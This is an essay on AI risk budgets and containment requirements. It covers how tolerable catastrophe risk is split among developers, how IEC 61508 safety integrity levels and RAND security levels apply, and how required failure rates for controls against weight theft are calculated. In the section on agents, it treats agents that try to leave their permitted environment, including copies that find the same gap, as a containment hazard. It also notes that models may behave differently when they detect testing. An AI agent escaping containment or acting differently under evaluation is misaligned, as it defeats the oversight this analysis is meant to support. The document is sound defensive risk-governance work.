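Adding up the risks from separate hazards can greatly overstate the total risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked about 24 risks in a future where companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24. These minimum figures add up to 145%, which is impossible for a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance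 of at least one catastrophe would be at least 78%. If the smaller risks only ever occurred together with the largest, it could be little more than 10%. Dividing a risk budget among them therefore requires knowing how much they overlap, which the separate estimates don't show.

Some hazards are not included in any developer's share because they come from a combination of systems. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that someone could do more harm by combining two models with slightly different abilities than by using either alone. Each developer could stay within its share while the risk from the two models together exceeded the total.

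A new developer also changes the shares. With six companies instead of five, each company's share for each hazard drops from 2.5 to about 2.1 in a million. The original five must all cut their risk by a sixth, even though their own systems haven't changed. Some security improvements take years, so they may not be able to do this in time. The regulator could take the newcomer's share from the reserve, but the reserve was set aside for another purpose.

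### The reserve for unmodelled hazards

The choice of half is arbitrary, but some reserve is hard to avoid. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that risk models cover only a selection of scenarios, so many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound can be good enough for comparing two security measures, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a system stays under a limit. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues that company policies should address the chance that a developer fails to anticipate a dangerous capability.

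A reserve of half is large enough only if the models capture at least half of the true risk. If they capture a tenth of it, developers who use their full allowance of 50 in a million have created a risk of 500 in a million, five times the limit. Staying within the limit would have required a reserve of 90%. Nobody can measure the missing fraction directly, but a regulator could check how often past incidents followed a route that the developer's risk model had left out.

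The share for a newly identified hazard should come out of the reserve, but no developer should be able to draw on the reserve because a known hazard has turned out to be expensive to control. Part of the reserve may also have to cover errors in the division itself. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, splits a budget among datasets, hardware and models. It cautions that the whole system may exceed the budget even when the sum of the parts does not, unless the budget leaves room for the error from treating the parts separately.

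### Accumulation over years and across developers

If a system has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, it gets through that year safely with probability 1 − p. If p stays the same and the years are independent, it gets through n years with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one catastrophe in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A risk of 0.1% a year accumulates to about 4.9% over 50 years. The same calculation applies to developers, so ten independent developers at 0.1% a year each create a combined risk of about 1% a year. Over 50 years, those ten developers accumulate 500 developer-years and a total risk of about 39%. If the annual risk stays constant indefinitely, the cumulative risk approaches 100%.

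A regulator can also work backwards from the total tolerable risk to an annual limit for each developer. If society tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe over 50 years, all developers together may create about 0.02% a year, so each of ten developers gets 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000. The expert survey describes a 10% risk over five years as intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. That is about 2.1% a year.

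Independence is a strong assumption. If ten developers all rely on the same security software, one flaw could expose them all. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than for ten independent developers with the same individual risk, but the chance of ten failures in the same week is much higher. Jackson and colleagues complain that independence is rarely justified but most current risk models assume it, partly because modelling correlations is so laborious. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45.

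If the first company to build a vastly superhuman system could stop everyone else from building one, only that first system's failure would matter, and the total risk would be closer to the average of the companies' risks than to their sum. Adding the risks is the better approximation for theft, escape and misuse of systems that several companies run at the same time.

The length of the period matters as much as the percentage. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer argue that the probability of catastrophe during a "deployment window" is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. If the window lasts a year, this threshold permits a 4.9% risk over 50 years, as calculated above. If it lasts three months and the developer is allowed 0.1% for each window, the permitted risk over 50 years is 18%.

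### Aircraft, rockets and reactors

Aviation divides its target equally. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit of one in a billion per flight hour is one of 100 equal shares, one for each assumed catastrophic failure condition. Because the limit is fixed in advance, engineers designing one system don't need to know how much risk the others create. But an aircraft with 200 such conditions could meet every individual limit and still have twice the intended total risk.

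American spaceflight used to work in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues report that a launch had separate limits on expected public casualties, set at 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and the blast wave. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) combined the three hazards under a single limit, which Koessler and colleagues give as 100 in a million, about the same as the old total of 90. The same rule divided the budget by phase of flight, with separate limits for launches and re-entries.

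Whether limits are separate or combined can determine whether a rocket is allowed to launch. FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* describes a Falcon 9 launch with an expected 86 casualties per million launches. The ascent and the first stage's flight back to Cape Canaveral accounted for 76, passing over Europe for 7, and disposal of the upper stage for fewer than 3. Nearly all of the risk came from debris, so the launch would have exceeded a separate debris limit of 30 almost threefold. It met the Air Force's combined limit of 100, but only after a plan to evacuate visitors, the press and other non-essential people from the site.

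The later launch rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, has no reserve for other hazards, which the FAA decides on case by case. That may be adequate for rockets, which can hurt people on the ground in fairly few ways. The rule also applies to each launch separately, so a company that launches a hundred times a year is allowed to create a hundred times the risk of one that launches once.

Britain's individual risk limit for nuclear plants, 1 in 10,000 a year, applies to each plant, so a person who lives beside two plants could bear twice that risk. Regulators can largely ignore this problem because most people don't live beside any plant. But a stolen AI model can do damage anywhere, so everyone is exposed to the risk from every developer.

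### Who gets the larger share

Dividing the tolerable risk equally among developers is easy to explain and leaves little to argue about, but a firm could split into two subsidiaries and claim two shares. Equal shares also give a small laboratory with a modest model the same allowance as a company whose systems run half the world's software, which seems wasteful if the laboratory doesn't need it.

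A regulator could instead give a larger share of the tolerable risk to developers whose systems do more good. Campos and colleagues recommend considering expected benefits within a company, where one management team can compare its own products. Comparing benefits between companies is much harder. Revenue is an unreliable measure, because a firm that sells entertainment may earn more than one that helps to find medicines. The people who benefit may also not be the people who bear the risk. Established companies would have an advantage over newcomers, because they could point to proven benefits.

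Another approach is to divide the budget so that meeting it costs as little as possible. Suppose developers A and B each create a risk of 10 in a million, and their combined risk has to fall from 20 in a million to 10. Removing one in a million costs A $1 million and B $5 million. With equal shares, each removes 5, for a total of $30 million. If A removes 9 and B removes 1, the total is $14 million. But the regulator would have to know both companies' costs, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own. B would also be allowed nine times as much risk as A, possibly because it neglected security for years and repairs have become expensive.

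Tradable shares would let the companies find the cheap solution themselves. Each starts with an allowance of 5. B buys 4 more from A at $3 million each, paying $12 million to avoid $20 million of security work. A receives the $12 million and does an extra $4 million of work, so both gain $8 million. Emissions trading works on the same principle, but it relies on inspectors measuring what leaves a chimney, and nobody can measure a risk of one in a million. A would be selling the difference between its allowance and its own estimate of its risk, so it would earn more by making optimistic assumptions. Koessler and colleagues already worry that risk limits give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and trading would strengthen that incentive.

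A limited form of trading already exists wherever one budget covers several hazards. *CENTRY* points out that one component can exceed its share if another has left enough unused. The same objection applies, because a developer could offset a well-measured excess in one place with a badly measured saving in another. With estimates as poor as they are now, equal shares with no trading look like the best of the four rules, because they depend least on the estimates, although they waste some money. The case for the other rules will become stronger if risk measurement improves.

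### How budgets go wrong

The simplest failure is for every developer to claim the whole limit, as in the example of the five companies. Developers understand this problem in principle. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" in which the overall risk of catastrophe depends on several developers. But a company can agree with that and still publish a policy that covers only its own models and doesn't subtract other developers' risk from the amount it allows itself.

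A company can also restart its risk budget with every release. If it compares each model with its previous one and accepts a rise in risk of 0.1 percentage points each time, ten releases add one percentage point, though no single decision looks reckless. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. They are mainly concerned with companies that use competitors' models as the baseline, which at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks appeared to do in October 2025. But using a company's own last model as the baseline has the same result.

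Clymer and colleagues propose a single assessment of all the AI systems a developer wants to run, together with the software and people around them. They would break this "macrosystem" into smaller parts, estimate the risk from each part alone, and then look for catastrophes that the parts could cause by interacting. The risk from a new release would then be added to the existing total rather than counted separately.

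Their assessment also covers internal deployment, such as using a powerful model to automate research before the public has access to it. A risk budget that starts on release day leaves this out. That is a serious gap for containment in particular, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and an agent can escape from a research cluster as well as from a commercial service. Campos and colleagues add that some loss-of-control scenarios could occur during training. Much of a company's real risk might therefore arise before release and go uncounted.

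The last problem is that nobody adds up the risk from all developers. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they examined expressed its risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity, so there are no published shares to add up. For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Google DeepMind declined to attach explicit acceptance criteria to its capability thresholds, which it called exploratory. According to Anterola and colleagues, no existing legal instrument enforces a shared minimum across companies, and California's law penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

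*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a scheme that could produce the missing figures. Developers would have to model their risks, including the dependencies between them. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying an AI system. But a regulator that checks companies one at a time still has to add up the results. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together many independent models. They also noted that governments have pressed the Panel to make cautious estimates, and AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to put the same pressure on a similar body for AI.

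### The case for a limit per system

A regulator might therefore reasonably set one limit for each system instead of trying to manage the total risk. An assessor can check such a limit without access to rival companies' secrets, and when a system exceeds it, it is clear who has to act. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies count the expected risk from competitors' systems as part of the background, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed limit removes this excuse, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't change what a company may do.

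Ignoring the total risk from all developers may also cause only a fairly small error. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, points out that there are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so one developer's risk should naively be three to ten times lower than the total. The post uses this to criticize companies that excuse their own risk as a minor addition, but it also means that dividing the limit by ten should be enough to account for the number of developers. Estimates of a single system's risk may well be wrong by more than a factor of ten, which would be a larger error than ignoring the other developers.

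This argument works for companies but not for models, since one company can release dozens. The limit should therefore apply to everything a developer runs in a year, including systems it uses only internally. The regulator should follow aviation's example and assume a generous number of developers from the start. In the worked example, assuming ten developers instead of five would reduce the share for each hazard from 2.5 to 1.25 in a million. Five more companies could then enter the market before the regulator had to recalculate the limit.

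## Calculating the strength the controls must have

A developer that knows its share of the tolerable risk can calculate how often its controls may fail. Engineers who design automatic protection for refineries, railways and factory machines already do this, and the international standard IEC 61508 sets out the method. Their field, functional safety, deals with equipment that has to work when something else goes wrong, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high.

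### From tolerable risk to failure probability

The engineers start with the inherent risk, which here means how often the tank would burst if it had no valve. They divide it by the maximum tolerable risk:

required reduction = inherent risk ÷ maximum tolerable risk.

Inverting the result gives the weakest valve they may install:

highest allowed failure probability = 1 ÷ required reduction.

Suppose a tank with no valve would burst once in ten years, and the company tolerates one burst in 5,000 years. A valve has to reduce the risk 500-fold, so it can fail at most once in every 500 times the pressure gets too high.

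The simplest version of the inequality R(c, s) ≤ T measures a control's strength by its failure probability and calculates residual risk as the inherent risk multiplied by that probability. This is correct only if a working control stops the harm completely and no harm can get around the control.

Only dangerous failures count in this calculation. A valve that opens when it shouldn't will waste some of the contents, but the tank won't burst. Similarly, an access system fails safely when it locks out a company's own researchers and dangerously when it lets in a thief. A security product's overall reliability figure can't be used in the formula because it includes both kinds of failure.

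### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before. Its limits on dangerous failures per hour apply to controls that have to act more than once a year.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 in a million |
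| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 to 10 in a billion |

The tank needs a 500-fold risk reduction, which falls within SIL 2. A valve that fails once in 150 times is also SIL 2, but it would be more than three times too weak. A buyer who asks only for "SIL 2" could get that valve, so the specification should include the required reduction as well as the level.

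If the required reduction is more than SIL 4 can provide, the engineers have to add a different kind of safeguard or make the process less dangerous.

For each level, the standard requires not only a low enough failure probability but also a good design process and redundancy, meaning spare components that take over when one breaks. These additional requirements are especially relevant to software. Engineers can measure how quickly valves wear out, but they can't measure software failure rates in the same way, because software fails from mistakes made in writing it and there are no failure statistics for mistakes that haven't been found.

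### Two theft attempts a year

The same calculation works for the theft of a model's weights. All the inputs in this example are hypothetical. Thieves make two serious attempts a year, where "serious" means that the attempt would succeed if the containment controls were absent. If a theft succeeds, there is a 5% chance that it leads to a catastrophe. The inherent risk is therefore

2 × 0.05 = 0.1 catastrophes a year.

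The developer's limit for this hazard is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the required reduction is

0.1 ÷ 0.0001 = 1,000.

The controls may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 serious attempts. At that rate the developer would expect one theft every 500 years.

The answer is exactly on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A developer using these levels should ask for SIL 3, because controls that only just qualify for SIL 2 would be ten times too weak. Two attempts a year are frequent enough that the standard's hourly figures also apply. One theft in 500 years is about 2.3 in 10 million per hour, and SIL 3 is again the lowest level that guarantees a rate that low.

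Under a stricter limit of 2.5 in a million for this hazard, as in the example with five developers and four hazards, the developer would need a 40,000-fold risk reduction, which is well within the SIL 4 range.

The next table changes one input at a time, making it ten times higher or lower.

| Inputs | Inherent risk per year | Required reduction | Highest allowed failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
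| Original example | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 attempts a year | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 attempts a year | 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% chance of catastrophe after a theft | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5% chance of catastrophe after a theft | 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Limit of 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Limit of 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

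Each change moves the requirement by one SIL. The limit is a choice, but the other two inputs are estimates that could both be wrong in the same direction. The developer needs a 100,000-fold reduction if both estimates are ten times too low, but only a tenfold reduction if both are ten times too high. An analyst who knows each estimate only to within a factor of ten therefore can't narrow down the required SIL beyond saying that it is somewhere in the table.

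### Crediting layers of protection

Few single controls fail as rarely as once in 1,000 attempts, so engineers usually combine several. In large plants, they mostly use a method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often the triggering event happens and multiply that by the failure probability of each layer that could stop it. If the result exceeds the limit, they need one more layer that provides the remaining reduction.

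Suppose the developer in the theft example has three layers. The first keeps intruders out of the company's network, the second keeps anyone inside the network from reading the weights, and the third blocks large transfers of data out of the building. If each fails one time in ten, all three fail together one time in

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000,

which just meets the requirement.

The analyst gives a layer this credit only if it could stop the theft by itself and an inspector can check that it works. The layer must also be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the event. If a single administrator's account can switch off both the second and third layers, the analyst credits only one of them, and the overall failure probability rises to 1 in 100. If the thief is an employee, the analyst gives the first layer no credit, because the employee is already inside.

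The analyst can also count measures that reduce the risk of catastrophe after a theft. If hospitals and power companies improved their defences until a stolen model had only a 2.5% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the developer's controls could fail in 1 in 500 attempts without exceeding the tolerable risk. But the developer should be wary of counting these measures, because it would be relying on work that other people pay for and could stop doing.

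### The same calculation for an agent

An agent's "attempts" are any actions that would take it out of its permitted environment if nothing stopped it. They might be deliberate, or they might be mistakes, such as connecting to the wrong machine while trying to finish a task.

Suppose, again hypothetically, that a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a year, that one task in 100,000 includes such an action, and that an escape has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. The inherent risk is

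1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.1 catastrophes a year.

With the same limit of 1 in 10,000, the controls may again fail in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. With ten attempts a year, that allows an average of one escape per century.

The developer knows how many tasks its agents carry out, but not how many thieves there are. The number of tasks can grow quickly, though. If customers run ten times as many agents next year, the allowed failure probability falls to 1 in 10,000, even if the model and its environment stay the same.

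How often the agents try to leave is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the model's behaviour, which can change with every new version. If agents try to leave in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no attempts. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, a problem participants raised at the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe.

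The chance of catastrophe after an escape is probably the input researchers know least about. Jackson and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no historical analogues. Researchers also have no agreed list of the steps in such a scenario, as they do for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons, but takes most of its examples from cyberattacks, where its method has been tested most.

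Attempts by agents are also less independent than the formula implies. Thousands of copies of one model may work in identical environments, and if one copy finds a gap, the others can probably find it too. An average of one failure in 1,000 attempts could come from a gap that is open to every copy for a few hours a year. The expected number of escapes would be the same as if failures were independent, but the escapes would all happen within those few hours.

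### Risk models of cyberattacks

A risk model is the most systematic source for the figures of two attempts and 5%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, covering attacks from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

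One study estimates an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each given that the previous step succeeded. The study first estimates the risk from attackers with no useful AI, mainly from past incidents and industry reports. It then estimates how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

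The models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI's dangerous capabilities. A thief who had stolen the weights would have this, so the models fit the second half of the theft example, where the 5% comes from. They would need some adapting, because they estimate expected damage in dollars per year and the example needs the probability of a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues warn that rare but enormous attacks may account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find such events hard to estimate intuitively. The models also don't account for improvements in defences.

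The experts' answers are as informative as the models. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and gave estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. If the same pattern holds for theft, the figure of two attempts a year is less reliable than the 5% probability. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable systems, which need the strongest containment.

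Some experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Ideally, experts would give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One participant apparently overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI.

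Because experts are scarce and expensive, Murray and colleagues used a language model for the other eight scenarios, prompting it to answer as five different specialists. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher, enough to move a containment requirement by one SIL.

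According to the models, AI available in late 2025 even reduced the risk in two of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected clumsy AI tools to hinder attackers and gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates. They sensibly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For now, the method is more useful for finding which inputs people disagree about.

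### Risk models of biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its model has six parameters: how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

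Righetti estimated the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The estimate rose to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, if AI could teach the laboratory skills and help plan the attack, and nobody added further safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record at prediction) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without this help from AI and 0.6% with it.

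*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger survey, of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. It covered any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is a different and in some ways broader event. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified capabilities. The three sets of central estimates are therefore fairly close on how much AI could multiply the risk, at five to seven times, but their baseline risks differ by a factor of three.

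These figures can replace the invented 5%. Suppose thieves steal a model with the abilities in Righetti's scenario and publish it, so that everyone in the scenario can use it, and defences take three years to catch up. The theft would add 0.85 percentage points of risk a year, or about 2.6 points in total. With two attempts a year and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the controls can fail in at most about 1 in 500 attempts.

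This result is close to the original answer partly by luck. The top of Righetti's range for the AI scenario is more than 80 times the bottom. If the added risk is equally uncertain, the required strength is uncertain by almost two SILs. The result also assumes that no similar model is already public. If one is, the theft adds little risk from this kind of attack.

Researchers can test some of the steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes Active Site's randomised trial of how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together.

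The forecasters also said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, they would associate it with only a doubling of the risk of an outbreak. By their estimate, a developer that used the fivefold figure directly in its risk model would overstate the danger.

### When no record exists to check a model against

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with the record of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened, and the models are meant to estimate the risk without waiting for one. They suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example by comparing one step with the results of a trial, or by varying each input to see which ones matter.

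They compare the scenario method that Murray and colleagues use with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. A network can include the defender's controls as variables, so it suits containment well. But a standard network can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods in response to a new defence. The number of probabilities that experts must supply can also grow exponentially as the network gets more complex.

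The workshop's participants leaned towards using several models and comparing the results. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but both show that one security measure helps more than another. That would be enough to decide which measure to buy first, but not to set a minimum strength, because the formula requires a value for the inherent risk, not a ranking of measures. Jackson and colleagues say that setting thresholds may call for conservative, upper-bound estimates.

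Participants also doubted that more detail helps when the data are poor, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. This counts in favour of the theft example's crude formula, whose three inputs may be about as many as the evidence can support.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argues that asking cybersecurity experts directly about the overall risk would give better estimates than building the risk up from benchmark scores, especially when the experts know more about the model than its scores. This may well be right for the overall risk, but a direct estimate made with today's controls in place doesn't show how the risk would change if the controls were stronger. It would be better to ask the experts directly about the inherent risk and then use the formula to find the allowed failure probability.

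### Turning the number into a requirement

Before writing the requirement, the developer must choose an estimate of the inherent risk. The central estimates of two attempts and 5% are a poor choice if the uncertainty is large. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a 5% chance that the true value is more than ten times higher and the same chance that it is more than ten times lower. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average inherent risk is about seven times the central estimate, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. The controls would then have to keep failures to about 1 in 7,000 attempts.

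A more cautious developer might want to be 95% sure of meeting the limit. Using the high value of both inputs would give a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, but both are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. Risk modellers usually have a computer draw a value from each input's range, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times. Here the inherent risk stays below about 26 times the central estimate in 95% of draws, so a failure probability of 1 in 26,000 is enough.

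The three answers of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 26,000 come from the same evidence. The most defensible is 1 in 7,000, because a limit on the probability of catastrophe requires using the average. The simple figure of 1 in 1,000 is correct only if the inputs are taken as known. Whoever sets the requirement should state which figure they used.

The requirement could then be a single sentence, such as "No more than 1 in 1,000 serious attempts to steal the weights may succeed, assuming up to two attempts a year." The sentence should include the assumption because the 1-in-1,000 limit depends on it. If the company detects three serious attempts by June, it has to redo the calculation. Most workshop participants also thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update to a risk model, and that updating on a fixed schedule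 alone is not enough.

According to Campos and colleagues, a control threshold of this kind gives the developer something to measure and combines the effect of many security measures in one number. The developer can decide how much protection it needs before debating how to provide it. Later, it needs evidence that the controls perform as required.

A security team still has to translate a probability into specific locks, checks and restrictions, and most people in AI use a ranked scale for this.

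### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), for which RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and defines each security level as the protection needed against the matching category.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should withstand |
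|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets, who put moderate effort into any one of them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 should also withstand criminals and amateurs. To decide what each level requires, the researchers listed 38 ways of attacking a company that holds weights, and experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker. The researchers generally put a defence against a particular attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. They then consulted experts in further rounds and adjusted the lists, for instance by adding overlapping defences in case one failed.

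A security team can act on the resulting scale, which includes the extreme end that ordinary corporate security tends to ignore. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of the top state operations they know of, so a company that plans only for attacks it has read about will underestimate the danger.

RAND's scale does not specify which models need which level. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the scale to the know-how behind AI systems and call their framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes the protection an organisation would likely need against a given attacker and leaves the organisation to decide what is worth protecting. A requirement that covers only weights would also fail to protect valuable methods, some of which fit into a few lines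 of code or a short conversation.

### What a rank leaves out

Campos and colleagues' fictional example pairs a 60% score on Cybench with SL3. The score is easy to check. Murray and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% in 2025, the year Campos and colleagues published the example. SL3 is harder to check because its definition doesn't give the probability that a theft succeeds.

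The theft example shows why this matters. Suppose that of the two attempts a year, criminals make 1.9 and a state makes 0.1, or one per decade. Suppose also that SL3 works superbly against criminals, failing once in 1,000 attempts, but fails half the time against a state, which it was never meant to stop. The expected number of thefts is

1.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0519 a year.

If each theft has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is about 26 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The state makes only 1 in 20 of the attempts but commits 96% of the thefts. Even if the developer stopped every criminal attempt, at most 1 in 50 of the state's attempts could succeed without exceeding the limit. The required level of protection therefore depends on how often each kind of attacker tries and how often the controls fail against each, and the label "SL3" doesn't specify either rate.

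The top of the scale has the same problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the highest level into detailed requirements, describes that level as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. One assessor might take this to mean that nine attempts in ten fail, and another that 999 in 1,000 do. With two attempts a year, the first reading allows a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, which is 100 times the limit, while the second just meets the limit.

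RAND's feasibility scores give the rough likelihood that a single operation using one kind of attack succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 security, so they don't measure how well SL3 or SL4 performs. RAND also warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

Without failure probabilities, a developer also can't tell how much it gains by moving up a level. Going from the middle of SIL 2 to the middle of SIL 3 cuts dangerous failures tenfold. Going from SL3 to SL4 presumably helps a great deal against states, but there is no agreed estimate of how much, so the developer can't work out the remaining risk or weigh the improvement against its cost. It can't multiply a security level by another layer's failure probability either.

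The comparison with SILs is a little unfair, because SILs have weaknesses too. Estimating the failure probability of complex software is so difficult that people sometimes claim a level merely because they followed the recommended process for it. A fixed failure probability also suits a valve better than a defence against thieves, because a thief who fails can study the defences and come back with a better plan. One probability for all attackers would therefore be misleading, and RAND was right to tie its levels to particular kinds of attacker.

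A containment requirement therefore needs both a security level, so that the security team knows what to build, and a maximum failure probability for each kind of attacker over a stated period. Experts could estimate how well SL3 or SL4 performs, as they did for the factors in the cyber models. They would probably struggle most to estimate performance against states, since RAND found that its experts agreed much less about the capabilities of states than about those of amateurs and criminals. That estimate also matters most in the example above, where nearly all the risk comes from the state.

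## Allowing for risk that no control removes

The calculation so far assumes that better controls always lower the risk, but some harm gets past them however good they are. An employee who has permission to copy a model's weights can steal them without breaking in, and a misconfigured firewall can let attackers through. The risk of such harm is the residual risk floor, which a developer has to subtract from the tolerable risk before working out how often the controls may fail.

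### The floor in the formula

If the controls fail with probability p, then

residual risk = inherent risk × p + floor.

Setting this equal to the limit and solving for p gives

highest allowed failure probability = (limit − floor) ÷ inherent risk.

The inherent risk here covers only harm that the controls could stop, so that no harm counts twice.

In the theft example, the inherent risk was 0.1 catastrophes a year and the limit was 1 in 10,000 a year, so the controls could fail in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. A floor changes that figure as follows.

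| Floor as a share of the limit | Risk left for control failures, per year | Highest allowed failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Nine-tenths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The whole limit | 0 | 0 |

If the floor, the risk that no control removes, is nine-tenths of the limit, the developer needs controls ten times stronger than with no floor, which is a full safety integrity level higher. If the floor equals the limit, only controls that never fail would be enough, and if it exceeds the limit, even those would be insufficient. The developer would then have to lower the floor some other way, make the system less capable, or not build it.

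Errors in estimating the floor matter most when it is close to the limit. If a developer estimates the floor at 90% of the limit and the true figure is 95%, its controls need to be twice as strong as it thinks. If the true figure is 100%, money spent on better controls can't bring the system within the limit. Reducing the floor from 90% of the limit to 50% relaxes the requirement on controls fivefold, which may cost less than making the controls five times stronger.

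A floor is relative to particular controls. A stronger firewall does not reduce the risk from a dishonest employee, but requiring two people to approve every copy might. The developer therefore needs to know which other measures would reduce each source of the floor.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose two layers of protection each fail 3% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability

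0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or 0.09%.

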